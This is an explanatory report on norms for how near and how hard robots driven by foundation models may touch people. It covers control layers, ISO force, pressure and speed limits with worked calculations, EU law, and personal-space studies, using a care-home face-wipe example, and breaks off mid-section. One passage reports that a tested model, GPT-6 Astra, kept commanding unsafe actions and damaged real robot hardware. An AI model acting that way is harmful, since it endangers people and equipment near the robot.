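# Norms of Personal Space and Touch for Robots Controlled by Foundation Models

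## What a contact norm is and how foundation models control robots

A contact norm is a rule about when, where, how and with whose permission a robot may come near or touch a person. People follow similar, mostly unspoken rules with each other. For example, a barber may tilt a customer's head, but a train passenger may not do this to another passenger. When robots worked behind fences in factories, a ban on contact while the machine moved was enough. Developers now build robots on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. They want these robots to work in hospitals, care homes and private houses, where some tasks involve touching people.

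*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes an imagined care home in 2036 where humanoids (robots with a head, two arms and usually two legs) make beds, carry coffee and run baths. After lunch in such a home, a nurse might tell a robot to wipe soup off a resident's chin. The robot cannot keep its distance and do this job, because it has to put a cloth on a sensitive part of the resident's body, and it does so on the nurse's order rather than the resident's.

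### The parts of a contact norm

A contact norm must specify who may touch whom, on which part of the body, with what force and speed, for what purpose, with whose permission and in what setting. If one of these is missing, two people can disagree about whether the robot broke the norm. For the resident with soup on her chin, a complete norm might be that the care robot may lightly and slowly wipe her chin and cheeks with a soft damp cloth to remove food, if she has just agreed to it and is in her own room.

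| Part of the norm | In the example | A change that can reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Who touches whom | The care robot touches this resident | The robot turns to the man in the next chair |
| Body part | Chin and cheeks | The cloth reaches her eyes |
| Force and speed | Light pressure, slow strokes | The arm follows the same path three times as fast |
| Purpose | Removing food | The robot strokes her cheek to calm her |
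| Permission | She has just agreed | Only the nurse has agreed |
| Setting | Her own room | A dining room full of visitors |

The parts of a contact norm depend on one another. Pressure that suits the chin is too much for an eyelid, and consent to being cleaned does not cover being stroked. A norm about approaching someone without touching them specifies distance instead of force. Engineers also have to define "lightly" and "slowly" in numbers before they can build them into a machine.

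Permission is complicated because the nurse gives the order but the resident is the one touched. Roboticists often use the term "bystander" for anyone near the robot who is not giving it instructions, so the resident counts as a bystander even though the robot is wiping her face.

### Four questions about one wipe

After the robot wipes a resident's face, we can ask whether the contact injured her, whether it was comfortable, what it meant to her and whether the robot had permission. Each question needs different evidence. Injury depends on force, pressure and the state of the skin, and an engineer can measure force and pressure beforehand on a dummy. The resident's reports and reactions show whether she was comfortable. Meaning depends on what she takes the touch to express, which varies with her history and with who is watching. Permission depends on what somebody agreed to, which sensors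 in the robot's hand can't detect.

A wipe can fail on any one of these alone. A man with thin skin and little feeling in his cheek asks for the wipe, enjoys the warm cloth and thinks nothing more of it, but has a bruise by evening. Another resident agrees to the wipe and is neither harmed nor offended, but hates it because the cloth is cold and the robot's arm swings in from the edge of her view. A third agrees and the cloth is soft, but she feels handled like an infant because the robot cleans her chin in front of her visiting grandchildren. In another case, the robot enters the wrong room and wipes the face of a neighbour with dementia. She finds the warmth pleasant and takes it for kindness, but neither she nor anyone who may decide for her had agreed to it.

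In *Humanoid Factors*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) draw a related division for humanoids in general. They ask whether the robot fits its physical surroundings, whether people can follow its reasoning, whether it meets social expectations, and whether its conduct is accountable and acceptable. They argue that even when a humanoid can act safely, someone must also ask whether it should act at all, and under whose authority. They also warn that a single failure often falls into several of these categories. The face wipe is an example, since a touch without permission is usually unpleasant and often insulting. At least three of the four bad wipes above would have stayed within a force limit, so developers who are tempted by this overlap to measure only what is easiest would miss them.

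### From an instruction to a moving arm

Robots that run on foundation models usually have several layers of control, and a contact norm can be introduced at more than one of them. The top layer is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report from Google DeepMind, uses the VLM as the orchestrator, the reasoning model that plans the task by splitting a request into simple steps. The orchestrator passes each step in ordinary language to a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The orchestrator then judges whether the step has succeeded.

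The report's example is packing a suitcase for London. The orchestrator looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast and sends the VLA an instruction to pack the rain jacket. The VLA breaks this into steps of a few seconds each, such as picking the jacket up from the wardrobe, and sometimes breaks those into motions like closing the gripper.

For the face wipe, a sensible plan would be to wet a cloth, approach the chair from the front, ask the resident, wipe her chin and check the result. Whether the plan includes asking her depends on the orchestrator and on its developers' instructions, which can include a norm. Developers also decide which movements the orchestrator can request, because they declare VLAs and navigation interfaces to it as tools, as Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* explains. Instructions suit the parts of a norm that people already put into words, such as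 purpose, permission and setting. They are poorly suited to force, because "Wipe her chin gently" contains no number and the VLA determines how the arm moves.

The VLA's response to "gently" depends largely on its training data, so norms can enter there too. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from a new nonprofit called the Physical AI Safety Institute, describes one popular training method. Developers start with a trained VLM and reassign the least-used tokens in its vocabulary (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes) as codes for movements. They then train the model further on recordings of people steering a robot by remote control, paired with camera images and a description of each task, until it reproduces the recorded movements. The model learns the operators' manners along with their skill. If they always paused a hand's breadth from the face, the VLA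 will tend to pause there too. If they practised on a mannequin, the recordings won't show anyone flinching or how to respond when someone does.

Researchers have recently tried leaving out the VLA and having a general model command the arm directly. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and a real two-armed robot. At each turn, the model received camera images and readings from the arms and grippers. It responded with seven numbers per arm: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it should open. Software converted that target into joint angles, the arm moved, and the model received the result. This cycle could repeat for up to 40 actions.

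None of the seven numbers is a force, so how hard such an arm presses on a cheek depends on where the model places the target and how stiffly the arm resists being pushed off course. If the arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, a target one centimetre beneath the skin produces a push of about 5 newtons, ignoring how much the flesh compresses. At 2,000 newtons per metre, the same target produces 20 newtons. The readings also did not always show whether the gripper was touching anything. When a gripper had correctly pinched the thin wall of a bowl, its reading looked the same as that of an empty gripper, and only lifting the bowl showed whether the gripper held it. The stronger models made that check consistently, while weaker ones often let go of bowls they already held.

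When *Embo-Harness* (2026) had a general model command a robot's joints directly, without robot-specific examples, the model succeeded in 20% of attempts, well below its usual rate. Its skill therefore seems to come mainly from general understanding, with little learned sense of how a robot moves. The model also produced movements of similar size regardless of how long they were meant to take. This suggests the model may struggle to follow a norm about speed, because the same movement in half the time is twice as fast.

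Under both arrangements, a low-level controller drives the motors, typically correcting them hundreds of times a second. It can enforce a limit whatever commands the models above it send, which matters because large models respond too slowly to react to a flinch. Leet and colleagues placed two checks between the model and the motors. One trimmed commands to the arm's operating range, and the other capped how far the arm could travel in one action, to keep a sudden lunge from damaging equipment or injuring someone nearby. Both checks used only joint angles, so the cap was the same in front of a bowl as it would be in front of a face. A controller can limit force, speed and distance, but it can't account for the purpose of a touch or whether it is permitted unless another part of the system supplies that information.

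Whoever writes the test a robot must pass before it goes to work can also set a norm, because they decide what counts as failure. Leet and colleagues gave each trial credit for the furthest stage the robot reached, even if it later undid its own work. This is a reasonable way to track progress at stacking bowls, but a robot that cleaned the resident's chin and then poked her in the eye would still get full credit.

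### Why a pre-programmed arm is easier to govern

Most robots in use have none of these layers. Rachman and colleagues estimate that there are around 5 million industrial robots, most of them single-purpose machines that repeat a task such as spray-painting cars. The engineer who installs such a machine knows its path, tool and speed. The engineer can therefore list each place along the path where a hand or head could get in the way, and measure or prevent the contact there. According to the Physical AI Safety Institute, decades of research on robot safety have also dealt almost entirely with narrow tasks where safety is clearly defined, such as not hitting a person who enters the robot's workspace.

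No such list exists for the face wipe. The robot generates its path after the nurse speaks, based on her wording, the camera images and how the resident is sitting. A developer can describe kinds of contact and set limits on them, but the norm must also hold for contacts nobody foresaw. Small error rates also add up. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day.

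### What robots can do at the end of 2026

Foundation models have only recently begun to control whole humanoids. In July, Parada (2026) announced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that a DeepMind model could control an entire humanoid for the first time. Earlier versions had moved only the upper body. In response to one spoken request, Apptronik's Apollo 2 robot walked to a table, picked up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf. Fine handwork was less reliable, with success rates of 92% for unscrewing a light bulb, 44% for tying a rubbish bag and 40% for sealing a ziplock bag, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

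DeepMind followed with Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November, releasing it only to robotics partners. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, the new VLA moved Apollo 2's arms and hands while a reasoning model kept track of the job. The robot sorted metal brackets with 96% success, but the Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts.

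The main model-level safeguard DeepMind describes for robots around people is stopping. According to Parada, the reasoning model released in July is better at detecting people nearby and can stop the robot if someone comes too close. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that stopping for people who enter the work area is not a guaranteed safety-rated feature. Even if it never failed, it would not be enough for the face wipe, because a robot that stops whenever a person is close cannot reach the person's chin.

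Direct control of robots by general models has advanced faster than many in the field expected. In mid-2026, the Physical AI Safety Institute wrote that developers did not use language models to control robots directly because the results were poor. By October, *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) reported that a general model without robot-specific training had outperformed all the robot-trained models in the comparison on short tasks, with 73.2% success. In November, *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) presented such models as a promising route to general-purpose robots.

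In Leet and colleagues' tests on real robot arms, the best models earned 45% to 48% of the available points, mostly for partly finished tasks. The record score doubled about every 54 days between July and October, but it can double only about once more before reaching the maximum of 100%. All six tasks involved objects such as bowls, pens and bottles, and none involved a person's body.

A model can perform tasks well without handling contact carefully. Leet and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In simulation, the model beat all 40 published entries on a set of 42 tasks. Zhang's team stopped testing it on real robot arms after 33 recorded trials because it kept commanding unsafe actions and had damaged the hardware.

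The number of humanoid robots that such models could control is growing quickly. Rachman and colleagues report that about 2,500 were shipped in 2024. For the first half of 2026 alone, TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports about 19,100, and The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot* cites an estimate of over 22,000 from Counterpoint Research. Projections for the full year range from 60,000, in TechNode's report, to the 82,000 that Rachman and colleagues cite.

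The counts differ more on how the robots are used. TechNode's report puts over 70% of shipments in industrial and commercial uses. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* puts more than 60% in entertainment, performance, research and training-data production. It puts roughly 19% in service and guidance, the reported category closest to care work.

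## Force, pressure and speed limits in standards and law

Engineers have made more progress on whether a touch injures someone than on whether it is comfortable, what it means or who permitted it. Factories had to address injury once robots began working beside people without fences. They can turn to ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the robot's tool and the object it handles.

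The rules for robots that share a workspace with people used to be in a separate 2016 document, ISO/TS 15066. ISO moved them into the new edition of ISO 10218, published in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). In *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025), Nelson Shea, who chairs the ISO working group on industrial robots, expects ISO/TS 15066 to become a standard of its own later and the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 to lapse in spring 2027.

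These standards treat a contact as harmless if it stays below two limits for the part of the body it reaches. The limits are on force, the total push in newtons (a small apple weighs about one newton), and on pressure, the force on each square centimetre of skin. Both are meant to mark roughly where pain begins. A push of 40 newtons from an open palm is a firm nudge, but the same push through the tip of a screwdriver can break the skin. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that pressure limits therefore matter most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, and force limits for broad or padded surfaces.

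The limits have to apply to whatever touches the person, including any tool the robot holds. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Nelson Shea asks whether a robot too weak to hurt anyone would still be acceptable while handling a knife. The same question applies to a care robot that switches from a damp cloth to a razor.

### Bumps and clamps

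In a transient contact, the robot bumps a body part that is free to move away, while in a quasi-static contact it traps or presses the body part so that it cannot move away. People can tolerate much more force in a brief bump than in a clamp. For the back of the hand, the limit is 280 newtons during the first half-second of an impact and 140 newtons after that, according to *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022).

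The half-second limit on transient contact has caused confusion. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper named after the specification it examines, points out that the specification defines transient contact twice. One definition depends only on whether the body part can recoil, while the other also requires the contact to be short. The paper quotes guidance from the TÜV AUSTRIA Group, a testing organisation, that a transient contact lasts at most half a second and the person can withdraw afterwards. On that reading, briefly pinning someone's hand to a table would still count as transient contact.

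Wiping a face creates the opposite problem. The cloth stays on the skin for several seconds, but a resident who is sitting upright can pull her head back. The contact counts as transient if the definition depends only on her freedom to move, but not if transient contact must also be short. If her head is resting against a pillow, the contact is quasi-static on any sensible reading. Using the lower, quasi-static limits throughout is safer, because a developer can't count on a frail person to pull away.

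### Limiting force and keeping distance

ISO 10218-2:2025 includes three ways for people and robots to work together, according to IBF Solutions. In hand-guided control, a person steers the robot by hand. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people but keeps every contact below the force and pressure limits. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops so it never reaches a person while moving dangerously.

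For speed and separation monitoring, ISO/TS 15066 defines the smallest permitted distance between person and robot as a sum of six terms:

S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Zₕ + Zᵣ

The table gives a worked example in which an arm moves towards someone at 0.5 metres per second. The sensors and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to brake.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
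| Sₕ | How far the person can move before the robot has stopped | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s = 0.64 m |
| Sᵣ | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.5 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.05 m |
| Sₛ | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.08 m |
| C | How far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | 0.10 m |
| Zₕ | Possible error in the person's measured position | 0.05 m |
| Zᵣ | Possible error in the robot's measured position | 0.01 m |
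| S | Smallest permitted distance | 0.93 m |

More than two-thirds of this distance comes from the person's movement. Unless the system measures the person's speed, engineers have to assume the person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. If sensors showed that the resident was sitting still, the distance could drop to about 0.3 metres, but it would not reach zero while the arm was moving.

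Speed and separation monitoring is suitable when a robot is crossing a dining room, but useless when it is wiping a resident's chin. The robot's controller has to switch to power and force limiting before the cloth touches the resident.

### Where the limits come from

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study financed by DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers. According to DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, the researchers measured pain thresholds at 29 points on the body in 100 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metalworkers. They finished the project in 2014.

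DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes the procedure. The researchers held the body part in place while a machine pressed a rounded square plunger, 14 millimetres on each side, against it. The force rose by 2 to 5 newtons per second until the volunteer pushed a button when the pressure began to hurt. The machine recorded the total force, how far the plunger sank into the tissue and how the pressure was spread across the plunger's face.

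Pain thresholds varied widely between volunteers and between parts of the body. The median threshold was 15 newtons at the chewing muscle in the cheek and 58 newtons at the pad of the index finger. At the cheek muscle, the most sensitive tenth of volunteers felt pain at 9 newtons or less, and the least sensitive tenth only at 26 or more. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds than the other volunteers, while age made little difference within the range tested.

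For pressure, ISO/TS 15066 sets the limit at the 75th percentile of each of these ranges, so about three-quarters of the volunteers had already reported pain before the pressure reached it. For example, the median peak pressure at which the chewing muscle began to hurt was 66 newtons per square centimetre, but the limit is 110. A contact at the limit would therefore hurt most people slightly, even though engineers often describe these values as the point where pain begins.

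The force limits have weaker support, because they come mostly from a review of older literature. Slides from Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, separate the values verified in volunteer studies from those taken unverified from the literature. The force limit for the face is 65 newtons, roughly the weight of a 6.6-kilogram object, but nine in ten of the Mainz volunteers felt pain at the cheek by the time the force reached 26 newtons. Part of the gap arises because the Mainz plunger was small, while the force limits are intended for broad contacts. Still, a developer who checked only force could approve a contact that hurts almost everyone.

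Pain serves as the threshold partly because researchers can ask volunteers to stop a test as soon as it hurts, but can't ethically bruise them to learn when bruises form. Pain also usually comes before injury in healthy people. The Mainz researchers recorded 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements, all small and on the pelvis, thigh or calf. DGUV concludes that pain thresholds are a safe limit for clamping and compression in healthy people.

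Pain onset is a poor guide to most other effects of a touch. The volunteers knew what the plunger would do and could stop it with a button, so their answers don't indicate how frightened they would be if a robot they hadn't noticed pushed them equally hard. A force too weak to cause pain can still be unpleasant. The plunger also pressed on the skin, whereas a cloth drags the skin sideways. A robot that wipes someone's face after every meal does this about a thousand times a year.

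Later experiments have not produced a single agreed set of limits. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact*, pressed slowly on 29 body parts of 40 healthy men and measured the onset of pain and the most pain they could bear. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* tested impacts on 37 people, using two contact surfaces and two places on the body. Its results differed considerably from those of earlier studies, and it attributes this to different contact conditions. It calls for a method of combining such studies before anyone treats the limits as definitive.

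### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot can't measure the force of a collision before it happens, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. ISO/TS 15066 does this with a simple model in which the robot and the body part are two masses and the soft tissue between them is a spring. When the robot hits the person, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, which is when the force is greatest.

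The energy of the two masses' relative motion is ½μv², and a spring compressed by a force F stores F²/2k. If all of the energy goes into the spring, the two amounts are equal. Solving for the speed gives the formula that *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) uses:

v = F / √(μk)

Here v is the highest permitted speed of the robot relative to the body part, in metres per second. F is the force limit for that body region in newtons, and k is the stiffness of the region in newtons per metre. The remaining symbol, μ, is the reduced mass, which combines the robot's effective mass mᵣ and the body part's effective mass mₕ:

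μ = (mᵣ × mₕ) / (mᵣ + mₕ)

The reduced mass is always smaller than either of the two masses. This reflects how a light body part gets knocked aside before the robot's full weight can bear on it. ISO/TS 15066 allows engineers to calculate the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the load.

An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts that is carrying 2 kilograms has an effective mass of 20/2 + 2 = 12 kilograms. The table uses the specification's values for a hand and a chest that are both free to move.

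| Quantity | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Effective mass of the body part | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| Reduced mass μ | 0.57 kg | 9.23 kg |
| Stiffness k | 75,000 N/m | 25,000 N/m |
| Force limit F for a transient contact | 280 N | 280 N |
| Highest permitted speed v | 1.35 m/s | 0.58 m/s |

The arm may move more than twice as fast towards a hand as towards a chest because the hand has a low mass, even though the force limit is the same and the hand is stiffer.

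If the hand is lying on a table, it can't move aside, so the calculation uses the arm's full 12 kilograms. The permitted speed then falls from 1.35 to 0.30 metres per second under the 280-newton limit, and to 0.15 under the 140-newton limit for sustained, or quasi-static, contact. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of these constraints, uses the quasi-static limit to represent a design in which clamping is always possible. Under that assumption, the arm can move at no more than about a ninth of the speed allowed for a free hand.

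The difference matters more for a robot that runs on a foundation model than for one in a factory. Nobody can list in advance the places where the foundation-model robot's arm could trap a hand, so the robot has to recognise them itself or move slowly everywhere.

Roboticists often complain that the model is too strict. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the resulting speed limits severely conservative, for two main reasons. Half the moving mass is often much more than the person feels, because an arm's effective mass depends on its pose and direction of motion. The model also assumes a perfectly inelastic collision, in which the robot and body part end up moving together, but in real collisions they usually bounce apart a little. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* found that calculating the mass from the arm's actual pose and direction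 generally allows higher speeds.

These criticisms are reasonable for a factory, where a slower arm costs money and the people nearby are healthy workers, but less persuasive for a care home. The model is also too lenient in one respect, because it covers the collision but not what the motors do afterwards. An arm that moves slowly towards a target beneath the skin will hit gently and then keep pushing. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, it reaches the face's 65-newton limit if the target is 3.3 centimetres too deep, however slowly it moves. A robot therefore needs a separate force limit as well as a speed limit.

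### The limits on a resident's face

The industrial standards do not provide for a robot wiping a person's face. ISO/TS 15066 limits quasi-static contact with the face to a force of 65 newtons and a pressure of 110 newtons per square centimetre, but gives no value for transient contact. Fraunhofer IFF noted in 2019 that impacts to the head and neck were "currently not allowed". Installers are supposed to prevent contact with the face wherever they reasonably can. This is sensible in a factory, where a robot arm has no good reason to touch a worker's face and any such contact is an accident.

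A developer might borrow the 65-newton limit for the wipe anyway. The specification gives the face a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 4.4 kilograms. Under that limit, the 12-kilogram arm could approach at no more than 0.13 metres per second, or 0.07 if the resident's head is against a headrest. Both speeds are well below the 0.25 metres per second that IBF Solutions gives as the maximum for an industrial robot's reduced-speed mode.

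Padding raises the permitted speed considerably. A sponge in the robot's hand acts as a second spring, and if its stiffness is 10,000 newtons per metre, sponge and face together have a stiffness of about 8,800. The permitted speed for an unsupported head then rises to 0.39 metres per second, as long as the sponge is thick enough not to be squashed flat. The safe speed of a robot holding a cloth therefore depends on how it has folded the cloth.

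Even a correct calculation would use an unsuitable limit. The 20-newton push from a stiff arm, described earlier, is less than a third of the face limit, but more than the 15 newtons at which the median Mainz volunteer felt pain in the cheek. A soft cloth spreads the force better than a plunger does, so 20 newtons might not hurt, but it would still be unusually forceful for wiping someone's chin.

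The table also has only one limit for the whole face. Its value comes from the chewing muscle, a thick pad over the jaw that is very different from the lips, eyelids and bridge of the nose. A contact norm that allows the robot to clean the chin and cheeks but keeps it away from the eyes needs at least two limits.

Applying the limits to frail people is a bigger problem. DGUV warns that the results "cannot readily be transferred to sick people", and the oldest volunteer was 66, younger than most care-home residents. Age made little difference to when the volunteers felt pain, but this is little evidence about people in their eighties, and none about how easily their skin tears. Someone who takes blood thinners may bruise from a push that doesn't hurt. A resident who has lost feeling in her cheek after a stroke may have a very high pain threshold there and very fragile skin, so a limit based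 on her own pain would be too high to protect her.

The formula gives an absurd speed limit for children if users change only the hand's mass. A child's hand is lighter than an adult's, which reduces μ and so raises the permitted speed. If the hand's effective mass is 0.3 kilograms instead of 0.6, the limit for the 12-kilogram arm rises from 1.35 to 1.89 metres per second. The calculation also needs a lower force limit and a corrected stiffness, but the Mainz study had no volunteers under 18, so it does not provide those values.

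For these groups, a developer could start from the most sensitive volunteers instead of the 75th percentile. At the cheek, that would mean staying below 9 newtons, and further below for thin or damaged skin. The Mainz data can't show how much further, so clinicians who treat such skin would have to help set the limit, perhaps for each resident.

Standard-setters have begun to address more than accidental bumps and clamps. A draft ISO standard, 21260, sorts contact between people and machines by how often it happens, with separate groups for static and sliding contact. It sets thresholds for each group, including limits on the energy transferred to the body. Wiping a person's face involves frequent, sliding contact, so these categories suit it better than "bump" or "clamp".

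### Which robots the standards cover

ISO 10218 does not apply to care robots, although their developers often cite its limits. Part 2 excludes healthcare, consumer products in the home, and service robots that the public can access, and Part 1 has similar exclusions and does not cover hazards that arise when the public, people of all ages or adults who are not at work have access (ISO, 2025). Neither part covers the hazards of a robot that moves on a mobile base. Several of these exclusions apply to a humanoid in a care home.

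ISO 13482 is more relevant. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, according to the title listed in *Robotics* by DIN, Germany's national standards body. ISO is replacing it with a broader edition for service robots in personal and commercial use, which will still exclude industrial and medical applications. A robot that wipes soup off a chin would probably fall within the new edition's scope, but the same robot cleaning a wound might count as medical and fall outside it, even if it used the same cloth and force.

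The 2024 draft of the new edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, has separate clauses on collisions and on physical contact during human-robot interaction. This separation matters for care because it allows for touch that is part of the robot's job. Other clauses cover mental stress, a robot's autonomous decisions, people's awareness of robots and force control.

In June 2026, ISO listed the revision of ISO 13482 as a final draft in the approval phase. In *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, the testing company Intertek has since advertised a webinar on an "updated EN ISO 13482:2026 standard", so the new edition may already be out or close to publication. Until a manufacturer has confirmed that it is out, the 2014 edition is safer to cite.

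Cutting the power is a standard way to make an industrial arm safe, but a two-legged humanoid needs power to balance and can fall on the person it was helping if it loses power. ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay upright. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, an earlier stage than the revision of ISO 13482 had reached. The draft applies only to workplaces where the public is excluded or has restricted access, and it refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482, for robots elsewhere.

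China has moved faster on standards for humanoids. Its first six national standards for them take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They include a recommended top speed of 0.5 metres per second when a robot approaches a person, about half an adult's strolling pace. A single number is easy to test and remember, but this limit does not vary with the robot's mass, and a heavy humanoid walking into someone at that speed delivers far more energy than a light one. The limit is also several times too fast for a hand moving toward a face.

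### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

ISO standards are voluntary, but they can carry legal weight in the European Union. If the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a machine that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. IBF Solutions reports that the Commission listed both parts of ISO 10218:2025 on 7 September 2026 under the Machinery Directive of 2006, which is about to be replaced.

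Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, is due to replace the Directive on 20 January 2027. Unlike the Directive, it applies directly in every member state without national implementing laws. Under its safety requirements for moving parts, manufacturers must prevent contact that leads to hazardous situations, and they must also prevent psychological stress that interacting with the machine may cause. They must adapt these measures to whether people only share a space with the machine or also interact with it.

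The Regulation's ergonomics requirements also oblige manufacturers to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue, and physical and psychological stress to the minimum possible. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must respond to people appropriately, through words, gestures or movement, and communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand. For a care robot, this could mean saying that it is about to wipe someone and showing the cloth before raising its arm.

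The Regulation defines operators as the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine. The nurse who gives the order fits this definition, but the resident in the chair generally does not. She is an "exposed person" under the Regulation, meaning someone wholly or partly in the danger zone. The requirement on contact and stress from moving parts is not limited to operators, so it can protect her, but the duty to explain planned actions applies only to operators. A manufacturer could therefore follow the text and still build a robot that explains what it is about to do to the nurse but not to the resident it touches.

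The Regulation also sets no numerical limit for stress, although a robot could frighten the resident without touching her by leaning in too close and too quickly. A manufacturer can use a force gauge to show that a wipe stays below 9 or 65 newtons, but has no equally accepted instrument for showing that the resident was calm. The draft of ISO 13482 could help because it has a clause on mental stress and an annex that relates its requirements to the Regulation's.

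## Personal space and how close a robot may come

Personal space is the area around a person in which someone else's approach causes discomfort. Researchers measure it with a standard method, the stop-distance task, which Oechsner, Leusmann and colleagues (2025) describe in *Influence of Perceived Danger on Proxemics in Human-Robot Object Handovers*. Somebody moves towards a volunteer until the volunteer first feels uncomfortable, and the researchers record the distance left between them.

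Personal space differs from the separation distance that prevents injury. The arm in the earlier example needed 0.93 metres of separation while it was moving. A parked robot with its motors off needs none, but it can still be too close if it is 20 centimetres from a resident's face. Conversely, a resident who is used to a robot may be comfortable inside the distance it needs to stop.

People also tolerate some discomfort before they act on it. *CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026) therefore separates the distance at which a person intervenes, for example by stopping the robot, from both discomfort and physical safety. It recommends that a robot treat physical safety as a fixed limit, keep the chance of intervention low, and weigh discomfort against other drawbacks.

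### Hall's four zones

The anthropologist Edward T. Hall coined the term proxemics for the study of how people use the space between them. In *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), he divided the space around a person into four zones.

| Zone | Distance | Typical use between people | Example with a care robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Up to 0.45 m | Touch, close relationships | Wiping a face |
| Personal | 0.45 to 1.2 m | Conversation between friends | Handing over a cup |
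| Social | 1.2 to 3.6 m | Conversation with people one doesn't know well | Announcing lunch |
| Public | Over 3.6 m | Speaking to an audience | Crossing the far side of a dining room |

The numbers are less exact than they look. Hall estimated the distances by eye, using arm's lengths, close contact and the distances at which a threatened animal flees. He mostly observed and interviewed middle-class adults from the north-eastern United States. Other researchers later gave more precise figures, which don't always agree. For example, Oechsner and colleagues end the social zone at 3.05 metres instead of 3.6 metres.

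A developer can't derive rules for touch directly from the zones, which describe where people usually stand for a given purpose. The zones imply that a robot wiping someone's face is behaving like a close relative, but they don't establish whether the robot may do this.

### What changes the distance

Walters and colleagues ran some of the largest early trials with robots, using wheeled machines 1.2 or 1.4 metres tall. On average, people let the robots come as close as 57 centimetres, measured from the person's trunk to the robot's. This is close to the 51 centimetres that Lauckner, Kobiela and Manzey cite in *Hey Robot, please step back!* as a typical comfortable distance between two people.

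The robot's task and appearance each changed the average distance by about 10 centimetres. People let a robot come to 49 centimetres to hand something over, but wanted it 60 centimetres away when it talked to them or drove past. They kept robots with humanoid features at 62 centimetres and mechanical-looking ones at 51. The robot's height made no difference. Individuals varied widely. In an earlier experiment, a large minority stood so close to the robot that they did not seem to be treating it as a social being.

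A humanoid also changes shape when it raises its arms. Gao and colleagues had a small humanoid walk towards 41 seated volunteers at 0.4 metres per second. The volunteers pressed a mouse button to stop it at the closest distance they found comfortable. They stopped it at an average of 62 to 66 centimetres when its arms were down and about 98 centimetres when its arms were stretched straight out, measured from the robot's centre to the centre of the chair.

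This increase of 31 to 36 centimetres is less than the 45 centimetres the arms reached forward, so the robot's hands ended up nearer to the volunteers than its chest had been with its arms down. The volunteers may have responded only to the nearest part of the robot, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate this from a reaction to its posture. But posture probably mattered too, because volunteers rated the outstretched arms about 3 out of 7 for comfort and the lowered arms just over 4, even though they had stopped the robot farther away when its arms were outstretched.

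A robot that stops at the average distance is too close for many people. The robot had to halt at 88 centimetres with its arms down, and at 147 with them straight out, to stay outside the stopping distance of 80% of the volunteers. Gao and colleagues calculate that a robot that starts with its arms out could halt at 147 centimetres, lower them and continue to 110 without exceeding a 20% chance of being stopped at any point. For the face wipe, this suggests the robot should approach with its arms down and raise the cloth only on arrival. However, the experiment used fixed postures, so it did not test how people react to an arm rising in front of them.

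Oechsner and colleagues tested whether the object in the robot's hand matters. In a laboratory kitchen, a ceiling-mounted arm brought 48 people nine objects, from a sponge to a chef's knife, with the handles of sharp ones pointing towards the person. Participants set the arm's speed and stopping distance with two sliders and repeated the approach until they were comfortable. The results fitted two straight lines, in which d is how dangerous people in an earlier survey considered the object, from 0 to 100:

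distance in centimetres = 15.2 + 0.144d

speed in centimetres per second = 73.3 − 0.105d

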